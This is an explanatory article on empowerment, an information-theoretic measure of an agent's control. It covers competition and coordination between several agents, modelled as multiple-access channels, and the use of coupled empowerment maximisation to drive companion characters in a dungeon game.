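# Empowerment with Several Agents: Coupled Objectives and Competition for Control

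## What is empowerment, and what changes when another agent is present?

Empowerment measures how much an agent could change what it later perceives by choosing its actions. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a computer game. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is expressed in bits. An agent with zero bits of empowerment perceives the same thing whatever it does. Researchers use empowerment to describe how much control an agent has, and as a goal for artificial agents that have not been given a task. When several agents share an environment, each one's actions affect what the others can do, so one agent's behaviour may raise or lower another's empowerment.

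Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and a companion paper, *Empowerment*. They were looking for a single drive behind many apparently different ones. A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee does better with higher status in its group, and a person does better with more money in the bank. They argued that sugar, status and money all bring the same benefit, which is more options. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) added leading a gang and staying healthy to the list. There was also an evolutionary argument that, because death is a very sparse form of feedback and natural selection can hardly prepare an animal for every situation, a general preference for keeping options open might fill the gap. This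 remains a hypothesis about living things, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

### Actions as messages

An agent and its environment form a loop in which the agent's action changes the state of the environment, and the environment determines what the agent's sensor reads next. Klyubin and colleagues treated this loop as a communication channel through which the agent sends a message to itself. The action A is the input, the later sensor reading S is the output, and the environment connects them. The conditional probabilities p(s|a), the chance of each reading s after each action a, describe the channel completely.

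Mutual information measures how much the reading reveals about the action. It is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H stands for entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. If the agent presses them equally often, the lamps carry one bit about its choice. If it always presses the left button, the mutual information is zero, because its choice is never uncertain. The wiring is the same in both cases, so mutual information depends on the agent's habits as well as its situation.

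Channel capacity removes the habits. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings:

E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

The two-button agent has one bit of empowerment even if it never touches the right-hand button.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one outcome. Knowing the action therefore leaves no uncertainty about the sensor state, so H(S|A) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S), which is reached when every reachable sensor state is equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that this maximum is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach, so two actions that lead to the same sensor state count once.

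### A small grid, with and without company

The standard illustration is an agent on a floor of square cells. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. A step into a wall leaves the agent in place. On open floor the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner two of the steps fail and have the same result as staying put, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

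If a second agent stands still on one of the corner's two exits, the first agent can only stay or leave by the other exit, so it has two possible outcomes and one bit of empowerment. This assumes that two agents cannot share a cell and that neither can push the other, the collision rule that Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv used in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*.

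| Position of the first agent | Outcomes in one step | Outcomes in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 (2.32 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
| Open floor, second agent on an adjacent cell | 4 (2.00 bits) | 11 (3.46 bits) |
| Corner | 3 (1.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| Corner, second agent on one exit | 2 (1.00 bit) | 4 (2.00 bits) |

By blocking one cell, the second agent reduces the first agent's one-step empowerment by 0.32 bits on open floor and 0.58 bits in the corner. Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, an agent with few options loses more when one is removed. A third agent on the remaining exit would reduce the cornered agent's empowerment to zero.

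This calculation would be the same if the obstacle were not an agent. Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment also fell as an agent approached an immovable box. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, five-step empowerment instead rose from 5.93 bits on empty floor to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could reach the same cell with the box in different places. A nearby object or second agent can therefore remove options or add new ones, depending on how it responds to the first agent's actions.

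### What the sensor leaves out

The pushable box raises empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. When the agent could sense only its own position, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Their companion paper illustrates the same point with a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. This ability does not count toward the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result of it, directly or indirectly.

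The choice of sensor is thus part of the definition of empowerment. A value in bits always depends on both the sensor and the set of actions, which matters for any comparison between agents. Turning a page with the left or right hand produces the same outcome if the sensor registers only the visible page, but two different outcomes if it also registers the hands. Salge and colleagues point out that a designer can use this choice deliberately, since an agent whose calculation includes only its location will care only about freedom of movement.

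### Looking further ahead

One step is often too short to tell a good position from a bad one. An agent in a small closed room has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in a field if neither is next to a wall. The general definition therefore uses a sequence of n actions instead of a single action, and the sensor reading after the last one. The number n is called the lookahead, or the horizon in some papers. On an unlimited empty grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five.

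Most work uses open-loop sequences, in which the agent fixes all n actions in advance and does not adjust them to what it observes. This simplifies the mathematics because each sequence can be treated as one large action, but the number of sequences still becomes unmanageable as n grows. An agent with five actions to choose from at each step has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

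The lookahead can be too short or too long. The calculation leaves out anything beyond it, so a second agent two cells away has no effect on one-step empowerment, even if it is about to close the only exit. But if the lookahead is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all positions score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful and all-knowing agents find no structure in the world to act on.

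### Having options and using them

Under the empowerment maximisation rule, an agent estimates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and takes the action that leads to the highest. Klyubin and colleagues summarised the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." For example, an agent with a lookahead of one step has 1.58 bits of empowerment in the corner of an empty room and 2.00 bits in a cell along the wall, so it leaves the corner. It then steps into the interior, where it has 2.32 bits. All interior cells tie, so the rule gives it no reason to move again.

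Empowerment measures potential influence, so that agent's five options count even though it uses none of them. The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum in the formula is a hypothetical one for probing what the agent's body could do, not the one the agent follows. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests picturing the agent with its controller taken out. Empowerment is a property of the empty shell that remains, in its surroundings. Once a predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect and empowerment is zero, which gives an empowerment maximiser a reason to avoid predators without any explicit instruction to survive. Maximising empowerment is limited as a general guide to action because, as Salge and colleagues note, the agent will not pursue a goal that lies in a position with few options.

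Much recent work on assistance instead uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows, without the maximisation. (A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.) The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues. They used it because a system that learns from observation has samples of what people do, but none of what they might do under a more powerful policy. The agent standing still in the middle of the room has 2.32 bits of empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment. If it stepped north nine times in ten and otherwise stayed put, its effective empowerment would be 0.47 bits.

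Empowerment and effective empowerment are easy to confuse. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define effective empowerment over H steps as the mutual information between an agent's next H actions and the state that follows, given the policies of everyone present. They illustrate it with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and give the key-holder the higher value even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of empowerment proper, but a key that the agent never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment. Effective empowerment can therefore fall because an agent has lost options or merely because its habits have changed. Calculating it also requires data on how the agent behaves. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which uses the measure to train a text-writing assistant, needs the probabilities with which a human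 would write each continuation. These are unknown, so it estimates them with a pre-trained language model.

### The other agent is part of the channel

Now suppose the second agent no longer stands still. On each step it blocks the corner's eastern exit with probability 1/2, and the first agent must choose its action before knowing whether the exit is free. Going north and staying put still always work. Going east works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the corner, with the same sensor reading as if it had stayed. The environment itself is deterministic, but the second agent's moves make the first agent's channel noisy, so counting the reachable outcomes no longer gives its empowerment.

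For noisy channels with a finite set of actions and readings, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which computes the channel capacity and the distribution of actions that achieves it. It usually starts with equal probabilities for all actions. It then compares the readings each action produces with the average over all actions and gives more weight to actions whose readings differ more from that average. It rescales the probabilities to sum to one and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. In the corner, equal probabilities give 1.13 bits. The best distribution assigns probability 4/9 to going north, 3/9 to staying and 2/9 to trying the unreliable eastern exit, which yields 1.17 bits.

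If the first agent can see before each move whether the exit will be free, it has 1.58 bits half of the time and 1.00 bit the other half, for an average of 1.29. This foreknowledge adds about an eighth of a bit, even though the second agent blocks the exit as often as before. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the state of the world before acting never lowers average empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other agents lower empowerment when they make the results of an action harder to predict, and that an agent among regular or submissive neighbours can keep a high value. Regularity alone is not enough, however. A neighbour that always stands in the exit is perfectly predictable, but it leaves the cornered agent with the least empowerment of all the cases here.

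In symbols, if b is the other agent's action, the first agent's channel is

p(s|a) = Σ p(b) · p(s|a, b), summed over b

when the two choose independently. The factor p(b) describes the other agent's behaviour, and somebody has to supply it. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, describe two such loops as intertwined, with both agents' actions colliding in the next state of the environment. They model the collision as a multiple-access channel, communication theory's term for several senders who share one receiver. Neither agent can know what the other is doing at the same moment unless both draw on some common source of information, so the amount that each can transmit depends on whether one treats the other's action as known. One can also put the second agent's sensor at the receiving end of the channel. This gives transfer empowerment, one of the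 three terms in the coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) that drives some game companions.

Researchers choose p(b) in different ways. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) count the other agents' possible actions as noise when calculating an agent's empowerment, but set those actions to zero when the agent picks its next move. Yang and colleagues calculate a user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, and they suspect that this is why their assistant has little incentive to hold the bystander still. In the corner, with the same walls and starting positions, the first agent has 1.58 bits of empowerment if it assumes a neighbour that will always step aside, 1.17 if it assumes one that tosses a coin, and 1.00 if it assumes one that means to block it.

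## Can two agents both have full control of a shared environment?

Two agents can both have full control of a shared environment if their actions affect separate parts of it. If both act on the same part, one agent's actions can reduce the other's control, sometimes to zero. How much control each agent loses depends on how the environment combines their actions.

### Independence, rivalry and zero-sum conflict

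Two agents are independent when nothing one does changes the other's empowerment. For example, two people in separate rooms, each with a lamp and a switch, are independent. Two agents are rivals when raising one's empowerment lowers the other's, whether or not the loss equals the gain. Zero-sum conflict is the strict case of rivalry, in which the loss always equals the gain, so the agents' total empowerment never changes. Other rivals can sometimes both gain from an agreement, which is impossible in a zero-sum conflict.

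*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the example of a bathroom with room for one. Two agents take turns, and each can stay where it is or move into or out of the bathroom, but neither can enter while the other is inside. When the bathroom is empty, each agent has two possible outcomes and therefore one bit of empowerment. When A is inside, A still has one bit because it can stay or leave, but B has none.

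The two agents' empowerment adds up to two bits when the bathroom is empty and one bit when someone is in it. If A takes B's place inside, one bit passes from B to A, as in a zero-sum game. If the occupant leaves, the other agent gains a bit and the occupant loses nothing for the moment. A selfish agent still has a reason to go in and stay there, because outside it could lose its bit at the other agent's next move, while inside it keeps that bit whatever the other agent does.

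Capdepuy's second example replaces the bathroom with a well. An agent that climbs in cannot get out unless the other helps, so it has zero bits of empowerment, while the agent outside has one bit because it can help or not. Each agent has one bit when both are outside, so neither gains from the other being trapped, and they are not rivals. But the agent outside also has no motive to rescue the other, because it has one bit whether or not it helps.

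Agents can compete strongly for control without the game being zero-sum. Capdepuy modelled an environment with two states, each of which gives a different agent most of the control, and described the contest as "close to a zero-sum game". When each agent used its best reply to the other, both ended up with about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although other policies would have given both about 0.15 bits.

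In the bathroom and the well, the agents affect each other by changing the state of the environment, which Capdepuy calls shared control. Agents can also hinder each other within a single step by acting at the same moment. Capdepuy calls this interference.

### Two actions and one outcome

Capdepuy and colleagues used a minimal model to isolate interference in their 2012 study. The environment starts in a fixed state. A and B choose their actions at the same time, and the environment moves to a new state R with probabilities p(r|a, b) that depend only on the two actions. Both agents then perceive R completely. The model leaves out sensors because a sensor cannot carry more information about the actions than the state it reads, so any limit on R also limits what the agents can perceive.

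This is the multiple-access channel, with two senders and one receiver. Shah and colleagues argue that agents with separate sensors form an interference channel instead, in which each sender has its own receiver. In the 2012 model, both agents see the same thing, so one receiver is enough.

Two quantities describe how much the pair can do. Total capacity is the most that the new state can reveal about the two actions when the agents choose independently. Joint capacity is the same maximum when they may coordinate their choices in any way:

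total capacity = max over p(a)·p(b) of I(A, B; R)

joint capacity = max over p(a, b) of I(A, B; R)

Joint capacity treats the two agents as if one operator controlled both. Independent choices are a special case of coordinated ones, so joint capacity is never lower than total capacity.

Neither number shows how the agents divide the control between them. For that, information theorists use the capacity region, the set of all pairs of shares that the two senders can have at once. If x is A's share and y is B's, any given pair of independent habits allows the shares that satisfy

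x ≤ I(A; R | B)

y ≤ I(B; R | A)

x + y ≤ I(A, B; R)

The expression I(A; R | B) is the information that R gives about A's action to someone who already knows B's.

With A's share on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the first two limits form a rectangle. The third can cut off its upper right corner along a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Other habits give other rectangles with other cuts. The capacity region contains all these shapes and every point the agents could reach by alternating between habits.

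Both agents can have full control at once if some rectangle keeps its corner and that corner gives each agent the most control it could ever have. Where a sloping line cuts off the corner and forms the edge of the region, moving along the line gives one agent exactly what the other loses, so the conflict there is zero-sum. From a point inside the region, both agents can gain. *On Capacity Computation for the Two-User Binary Multiple-Access Channel* (Bühler and Wunder, 2009) gives the two ends of the sloping line. At one end, A has I(A; R | B) and B has only I(B; R), because A's unknown action interferes fully with B's share while A's share has no interference. At the other end, the roles are reversed.

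This standard region is too large for agents that act simultaneously, because A cannot know what B is doing at that moment. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore define a second region in which the agents know only a common signal C, such as a shared past. The three limits become I(A; R | C), I(B; R | C) and I(A, B; R | C). If there is no common signal, A's share is at most I(A; R), which is its effective empowerment over one step. The examples below use shares from this second region.

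### One lamp and two switches

Many staircases have a single lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Suppose the lamp is on when the two switches are in different positions and off when they match. Engineers call this rule XOR ("exclusive or"). Two agents each control one switch. At each step they set their switches simultaneously, and each perceives only the lamp.

If B always leaves its switch down, A decides whether the lamp is on. A's share can then be one bit, while B's is zero because its action never varies. If both agents choose at random with equal odds, the lamp is on half the time whatever either one does, so both shares are zero. The two switches together still determine whether the lamp is on, so the pair has one bit that belongs to neither agent alone. Capdepuy calls this kind of contribution synergy.

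The transition between these cases is gradual. If B raises its switch with probability q, A's empowerment is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of B's choice. A has 0.53 bits of empowerment if B raises the switch one time in ten, 0.19 bits if it does so one time in four, and none if it does so half the time. This loss occurs whenever A cannot predict how B will use its switch, even if B is not hostile.

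When the agents act independently, their shares cannot add up to more than one bit. The information that the lamp gives about both actions is I(A; R) + I(B; R | A). Knowing A's action can only make the lamp more informative about B's independent action, so I(B; R | A) is at least as large as I(B; R). Therefore

I(A; R) + I(B; R) ≤ I(A, B; R) ≤ 1 bit

because a lamp with two states cannot carry more than one bit.

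Without a common signal, two agents that want equal shares fall well short of this limit. They can get at most about 0.21 bits each, when each raises its switch about one time in eight. With a clock that both can see, they can take turns. In even minutes B keeps its switch still and A chooses freely, and in odd minutes they swap roles. Capdepuy found by numerical search that this gives each agent 0.5 bits. Turn-taking more than doubles each agent's empowerment, although it cannot raise the limit of one bit. The XOR lamp is therefore zero-sum only when the agents already share the whole bit.

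The lamp also shows how a common simplification can overstate the agents' combined control. Suppose each agent calculates its empowerment on the assumption that the other's switch will stay down. Each then gets one bit, which is correct if the other agent does keep still. But the lamp carries only one bit in all, so the agents cannot both use the control they calculate, and adding their figures wrongly gives two bits. If each agent instead assumes that the other acts at random, both get zero, although one bit is available. Shah and colleagues avoid the double count by treating the other agents' possible actions as noise.

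### Other ways to combine two actions

If each agent has its own lamp and both lamps are visible, the environment has four possible states and the conflict disappears. Each agent has one bit of control whatever the other does. The capacity region is a full square, including the corner where both agents have one bit. Coordination can only reduce the total here. If B copies A, the two lamps always match and together carry one bit instead of two.

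Capdepuy and colleagues also studied a single lamp controlled by two agents. It is on if both choose "on", off if both choose "off", and on or off at random if they disagree. They call this the totalistic channel because the outcome depends only on the sum of the two inputs. An agent has at most 0.32 bits of empowerment even if the other's choice is fixed, because when the two disagree, the lamp still matches the other's choice half the time. If both choose at random, each has 0.19 bits.

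Capdepuy and colleagues found that a common signal lets agents in the totalistic channel reach new pairs of shares, which they explain as turn-taking. The benefit depends on which split the agents want. With a signal, B can keep still half of the time while both agents choose at random for the other half, which gives A about 0.26 bits and B about 0.09. Without a signal, B could get only about 0.06 bits when A gets 0.26. But strict alternation would give each agent 0.16 bits, less than the 0.19 each gets when both always act at random. Capdepuy's thesis confirms that agents can reach the highest sum of shares in this channel without coordination.

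In the erasure channel, the environment shows 0 if both agents choose 0, 1 if both choose 1, and an error symbol if they differ. The error symbol doesn't show which agent chose 0 and which chose 1. If B always chooses the same symbol, A has one bit of empowerment, because it can produce either that symbol or an error. If B chooses at random, A has half a bit.

| Channel | A's empowerment if B keeps still | A's empowerment if B acts at random | Total capacity | Joint capacity | Class |
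|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lamps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Non-interfering |
| XOR lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Weakly interfering |
| Erasure | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.585 | Strongly interfering |
| Totalistic lamp | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1 | Strongly interfering |

Capdepuy and colleagues classify channels by the effect of coordination. In a non-interfering channel, coordination raises neither the pair's capacity nor the shares that the agents can have. In a weakly interfering channel, joint and total capacity are equal, but coordination makes new pairs of shares available, such as 0.5 bits each for the XOR lamp. In a strongly interfering channel, joint capacity is higher than total capacity, so independent agents cannot reach the maximum. The 2012 definition of this last class also requires coordination to make new pairs of shares available, but Capdepuy's thesis includes the erasure channel based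 on the difference in capacity alone.

These names are misleading as descriptions of rivalry, because the classification shows whether a pair of agents could do more by coordinating, not how much control one can lose to the other. The XOR lamp is only "weakly interfering", yet B can destroy all of A's control over it by acting at random. In the "strongly interfering" totalistic channel, B can take at most 0.13 of A's 0.32 bits.

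### How much coordination can add

Capdepuy and colleagues computed joint and total capacity for a sample of channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes. They restricted the probabilities to multiples of one quarter, which leaves about 1.5 million possible channels. Joint capacity was never more than twice total capacity in the channels they sampled, and searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes found no exception. The totalistic channel reaches this limit, with a joint capacity of 1 bit and a total capacity of 0.5 bits. They noted that Thomas had proved a similar result in 1987 for channels with Gaussian noise, where feedback to the senders can at most double the total capacity.

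Joint capacity is easy to compute with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but total capacity is not, because the independence requirement can create false maxima where a search may stop. Bühler and Wunder showed that part of the theory behind the algorithm for total capacity is incorrect. In one of their examples, three points satisfy the supposed conditions for a maximum, but only one is the true maximum. *Nonlocal and quantum advantages in network coding for multiple access channels* (2023) repeats the warning, although an exhaustive search of the channels in that paper gave the same results as the algorithm.

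This flaw does not undermine the finding about doubling. An algorithm that stops at a false maximum underestimates total capacity and so overestimates the ratio of joint to total capacity. The flaw therefore could not have hidden any real exceptions to the limit, though it could have produced false ones.

The limit fails for larger channels. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) constructs channels in which the gap between the two capacities is arbitrarily large. For example, consider a larger version of the totalistic lamp in which each agent has 32 buttons and the environment has 32 lamps. If the agents press the same button, the matching lamp comes on; otherwise, a random lamp does. Coordinated agents can light any lamp, so joint capacity is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Independent agents rarely agree unless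 they restrict themselves to a few buttons, and their total capacity stays below 2.1 bits however many buttons and lamps there are.

Capdepuy and colleagues also compared the gain in capacity with the coordination it required, measured as I(A; B), the information that one agent's action gives about the other's. They expected the gain never to exceed the coordination, and this was true of most channels but not of the erasure channel. Its capacity rises from 1.5 to 1.585 bits when the agents make the same choice two times in three, a gain of 0.085 bits from only 0.082 bits of coordination. The researchers could not explain the result and suggested that the shared information might somehow count twice.

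In the same channel, a small amount of coordination can raise capacity by a much larger amount. If the agents agree 51 times in 100 instead of 50, the coordination is about 0.0003 bits and the capacity rises by almost 0.01 bits, more than thirty times as much. For small departures from even odds, the capacity gain is roughly proportional to the departure, while the coordination is roughly proportional to its square. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a helper receives information from the senders and returns a few bits to each of them. For a class of channels that includes the erasure channel, the ratio of capacity gained to bits returned grows without limit as the number of bits approaches zero.

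However, this extra capacity belongs to the pair and does not increase what the agents contribute separately. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that a common signal cannot raise the capacity once one subtracts the information already in the signal. For any given value of the signal, the two agents choose independently, so together they can add at most the ordinary total capacity. In the erasure channel, Capdepuy found that the sum of the agents' separate contributions is highest when each contributes about 0.52 bits, with or without coordination. Coordination is therefore more valuable to one robot with two arms than to two robots each seeking its own empowerment. For separate agents, its main benefit is a wider choice of ways to divide control.

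### Two agents in a corridor

Capdepuy and colleagues applied the model to two agents in a row of tiles. The agents move at the same time and cannot share a tile. If one agent tries to enter the other's tile while the other stays put or moves towards the first, neither moves. If both step towards the same empty tile, each has a 50% chance of getting it, and the other stays put. Each cell of the table gives total capacity first and joint capacity second, in bits.

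| Starting position | Actions: left, right | Actions: left, right, stay |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 and 2, non-interfering | 2.5 and 2.58, strongly interfering |
| One empty tile between them | 2 and 2, non-interfering | 2.92 and 3, strongly interfering |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 and 2, non-interfering | 3.17 and 3.17, non-interfering |

Two agents that can only move left or right do not interfere with each other's control when they start side by side, even though they can collide. Suppose A is on the left. If A steps left, it always ends up one tile to the left. If A steps right, it either follows B or bumps into B and stays in place, and both outcomes differ from moving left. A can therefore produce two distinguishable results whatever B does, so it keeps its one bit of empowerment. The same reasoning applies to B.

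The "stay" action changes this. If A tries to step right, the result is now the same as if A had stayed put, unless B also steps right. The agents have nine pairs of actions but only six possible outcomes, because four of the pairs leave both agents where they started. Six equally likely outcomes would give 2.58 bits, but independent agents can reach only 2.5 bits.

The extra action makes the agents rivals, because B now affects whether A has two distinct outcomes or three, but both still gain from it. If each agent steps away from the other with probability 1/2, stays with probability 1/4 and steps towards the other with probability 1/4, each has 1.25 bits, compared with one bit when neither could stay.

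With one empty tile between the agents, they conflict only when both step into the middle. Coordinated agents can avoid that combination of actions and use the other eight, which all have different outcomes and so give 3 bits. Independent agents cannot rule out the combination unless one of them gives up an action, so they reach 2.92 bits. With two empty tiles between them, all nine combinations have different outcomes, and the agents do not interfere with each other.

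That last result depends on the model having only one step. Over two steps, agents that start two tiles apart can meet and block each other. A one-step model also does not count how an action affects the other agent's later options, so it leaves out shared control, which causes the conflict over the bathroom. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to environments with memory, agents with partial perception or groups of more than two.

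Changing what the agents perceive can change the answer, even over one step. If A's sensor reported the position of A's own switch as well as the XOR lamp, A would have one bit of empowerment whatever B did. A would have full control over the switch position but might have none over the lamp, so we could not detect the conflict from A's empowerment alone.

Control of the XOR lamp becomes more fragile as agents are added. If each of ten switches reverses the lamp, a single agent that flips its switch with probability one half reduces the empowerment of the other nine to zero. If the ten agents take equal turns instead, each has a tenth of a bit of empowerment.

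## How does a game companion use coupled empowerment to help a player?

A companion driven by coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) chooses each action by predicting how many options the player will have, how many it will have itself, and how much it will be able to affect what the player perceives. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton tested such a companion in a small dungeon game. It fought enemies, followed the player and kept out of the way without being told to do so, though the basic formula needed two corrections.

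### Why scripted companions fail

A companion is a non-player character (NPC), a character that the game's software controls. Most companions follow rules that designers wrote in advance. For example, a finite state machine lists a character's modes of behaviour and the events that switch it from one to another. Such rules cover only the situations the designers thought of.

In *The Last of Us*, a girl called Ellie accompanies the player past enemies who must not notice them. Game Developer (2014) reported a talk in which Max Dyckhoff, an engineer at the studio Naughty Dog, explained that players would have turned against Ellie if she had given them away by jumping out of cover. The studio therefore made her invisible to enemies, which Kill Screen's *How Ellie's pathfinding made you love her* describes as a last-minute compromise on realism. This worked because the designers knew which mistake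 to guard against. They could not have done the same for a game in which a program generates levels or rules that no designer has seen.

In *Sarah and Sally*, Cerny attributes the difficulty to a combination of two hard problems, modelling the player and planning cooperatively. Cerny avoided both by designing a puzzle game in which a good sidekick was easy to program. Other researchers have given companions an explicit model of what the player wants. One such system, CAPIR, breaks a game into subtasks and estimates which one the player is pursuing, but a designer must define them in advance.

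Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that needed no list of tasks. They gave it three duties that should apply in most games: keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and stay alive so it can keep helping. The second duty includes "operational proximity", which means the companion stays where it can affect the player's situation, even if that is far from the player. For example, a companion that can only work door controls may be most useful at a distant terminal.

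### From painting classes to dungeons

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues introduced CEM earlier in 2016 in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, a paper on computational creativity, the study of software that makes or helps to make art. They began with a painting class in which students suggest brushes and materials to each other while the teacher restricts them to certain techniques. They interpreted support as helping someone overcome constraints and antagonism as imposing constraints. Temporary antagonism can be good for the other person. A robot marimba player could support a pianist by playing a tune that leaves many possible replies. A drawing program could challenge its human partner by allowing only thick brushes.

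Empowerment gave them a way to measure such constraints. For two agents, their rule was to choose the action that maximises

α · (the other agent's expected empowerment) + (1 − α) · (one's own expected empowerment)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the other agent counts. The paper contains predictions about existing art and music systems but no experiments.

If the companion is far from the player, the player's empowerment gives it no reason to come back, because nothing it does in the next few steps changes the player's options. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) shows this in a simulation where, once a robot was far enough from a human, the human's empowerment was the same wherever the robot stood.

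The companion paper closes the gap with transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings. For a companion C and a player P, it is

E_T = max over p(a_C) of I(S_P; A_C)

The measure counts harmful influence as well as help, so it rises when the companion can block or shoot the player. It also rises when the companion is merely in view, because the player can then see the companion move. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) uses a narrower version that counts only the influence of one agent's action on the other agent's next action.

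### One decision, step by step

The characters in the dungeon game take turns. If the player acts at time t, the companion acts at t+1, the enemies at t+2, the player again at t+3 and the companion again at t+4. At t+1, the companion takes the action a that maximises

α_P · 𝔼[E_P at t+3] + α_T · 𝔼[E_T at t+4] + α_C · 𝔼[E_C at t+4]

Here E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's own, and E_T is the transfer empowerment from companion to player. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the outcomes the companion predicts for action a. The three weights α set how much each term counts.

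Suppose an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion is facing the enemy. The companion evaluates each of its possible actions as follows:

1. It predicts what its action and the enemies' replies will lead to. If it shoots, the enemy dies. If it idles, the enemy shoots the player.
2. It calculates the player's empowerment at t+3, when the player is next able to act. If the player is dead by then, the value is zero.
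3. It goes through everything the player might do at t+3, treating all the player's actions as equally likely, and predicts the state that each would lead to at t+4.
4. It calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in each of those states, and averages them.
5. It multiplies the three results by their weights and adds them up.

The companion then takes the action with the highest total, without considering the player's goals. Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that these goals enter indirectly, because giving more options to someone with a goal can be seen as helping them reach it. This holds only if progress in the game brings more options. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) state this condition in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, their follow-up paper on adversaries, and say that most games meet it, since players usually gain items, units or stronger weapons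 as they advance.

### The dungeon tests

In the test game, the player and the companion fight enemies on their way through rooms and corridors to a goal. Every character has health points and can move one step in any of four directions, shoot or idle. Shots travel a limited distance in the direction the character is facing. Enemies are fully predictable because they always chase or shoot the nearest character that is not an enemy. The player and the companion each sense their own position, direction and health, plus anything within two cells. The player also senses whether the game is running, lost or won.

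The researchers used a lookahead of 2 and weights of 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.3 for transfer empowerment and 0.2 for the companion's own. They found these weights by experimenting with the same game and kept them for every test.

These tests produced only qualitative evidence. The researchers designed each scene to probe a particular duty, then described what the companion did and mapped the empowerment values behind it. They did not measure how often it helped, compare it with a scripted companion or study how people liked playing with it. A later master's thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions*, ran 39,240 test games and found no supportive behaviour. The 2016 tests also kept the game's rules fixed, so they did not directly test the companion in a world its designers had not foreseen. Salge later told CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, that the team could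 change the rules and the companion would adapt (*Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*).

### Protecting the player

In the first scene, an enemy was ready to kill the player, and the companion, which was facing the enemy, killed it. The map of the player's empowerment shows that the companion had two good choices. It could shoot the enemy from close range or step into the line of fire and take the bullet. Positions from which the companion faced the player scored lower, because the companion could then shoot the player.

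The companion defended the player whenever the player's empowerment had a positive weight, whatever the other two weights were, and even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues say that if this weight were zero, the companion would not take the player into account, because it would have no access to the player's sensor. This explanation is incomplete, since transfer empowerment also depends on what the player senses.

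The plain formula made the companion protect the player only if its lookahead was larger than the player's health. In many games, a character with one health point left can run and shoot as well as a healthy one, so a wound takes away no options until the last point is gone. When the player's health exceeded the lookahead, shooting the player scored the same as not shooting. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalled that with ten health points, the companion ignored the loss of the first eight or nine and "would even shoot you once in a while".

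A longer lookahead would reveal the danger, but for a player with ten health points it would have to cover eleven turns, or about 363 million action sequences with six possible actions per turn. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) proposes a faster approximate search because the exact calculation scales badly, and it cites the companion as one use for empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues also worried that a companion with a long lookahead would be too cautious.

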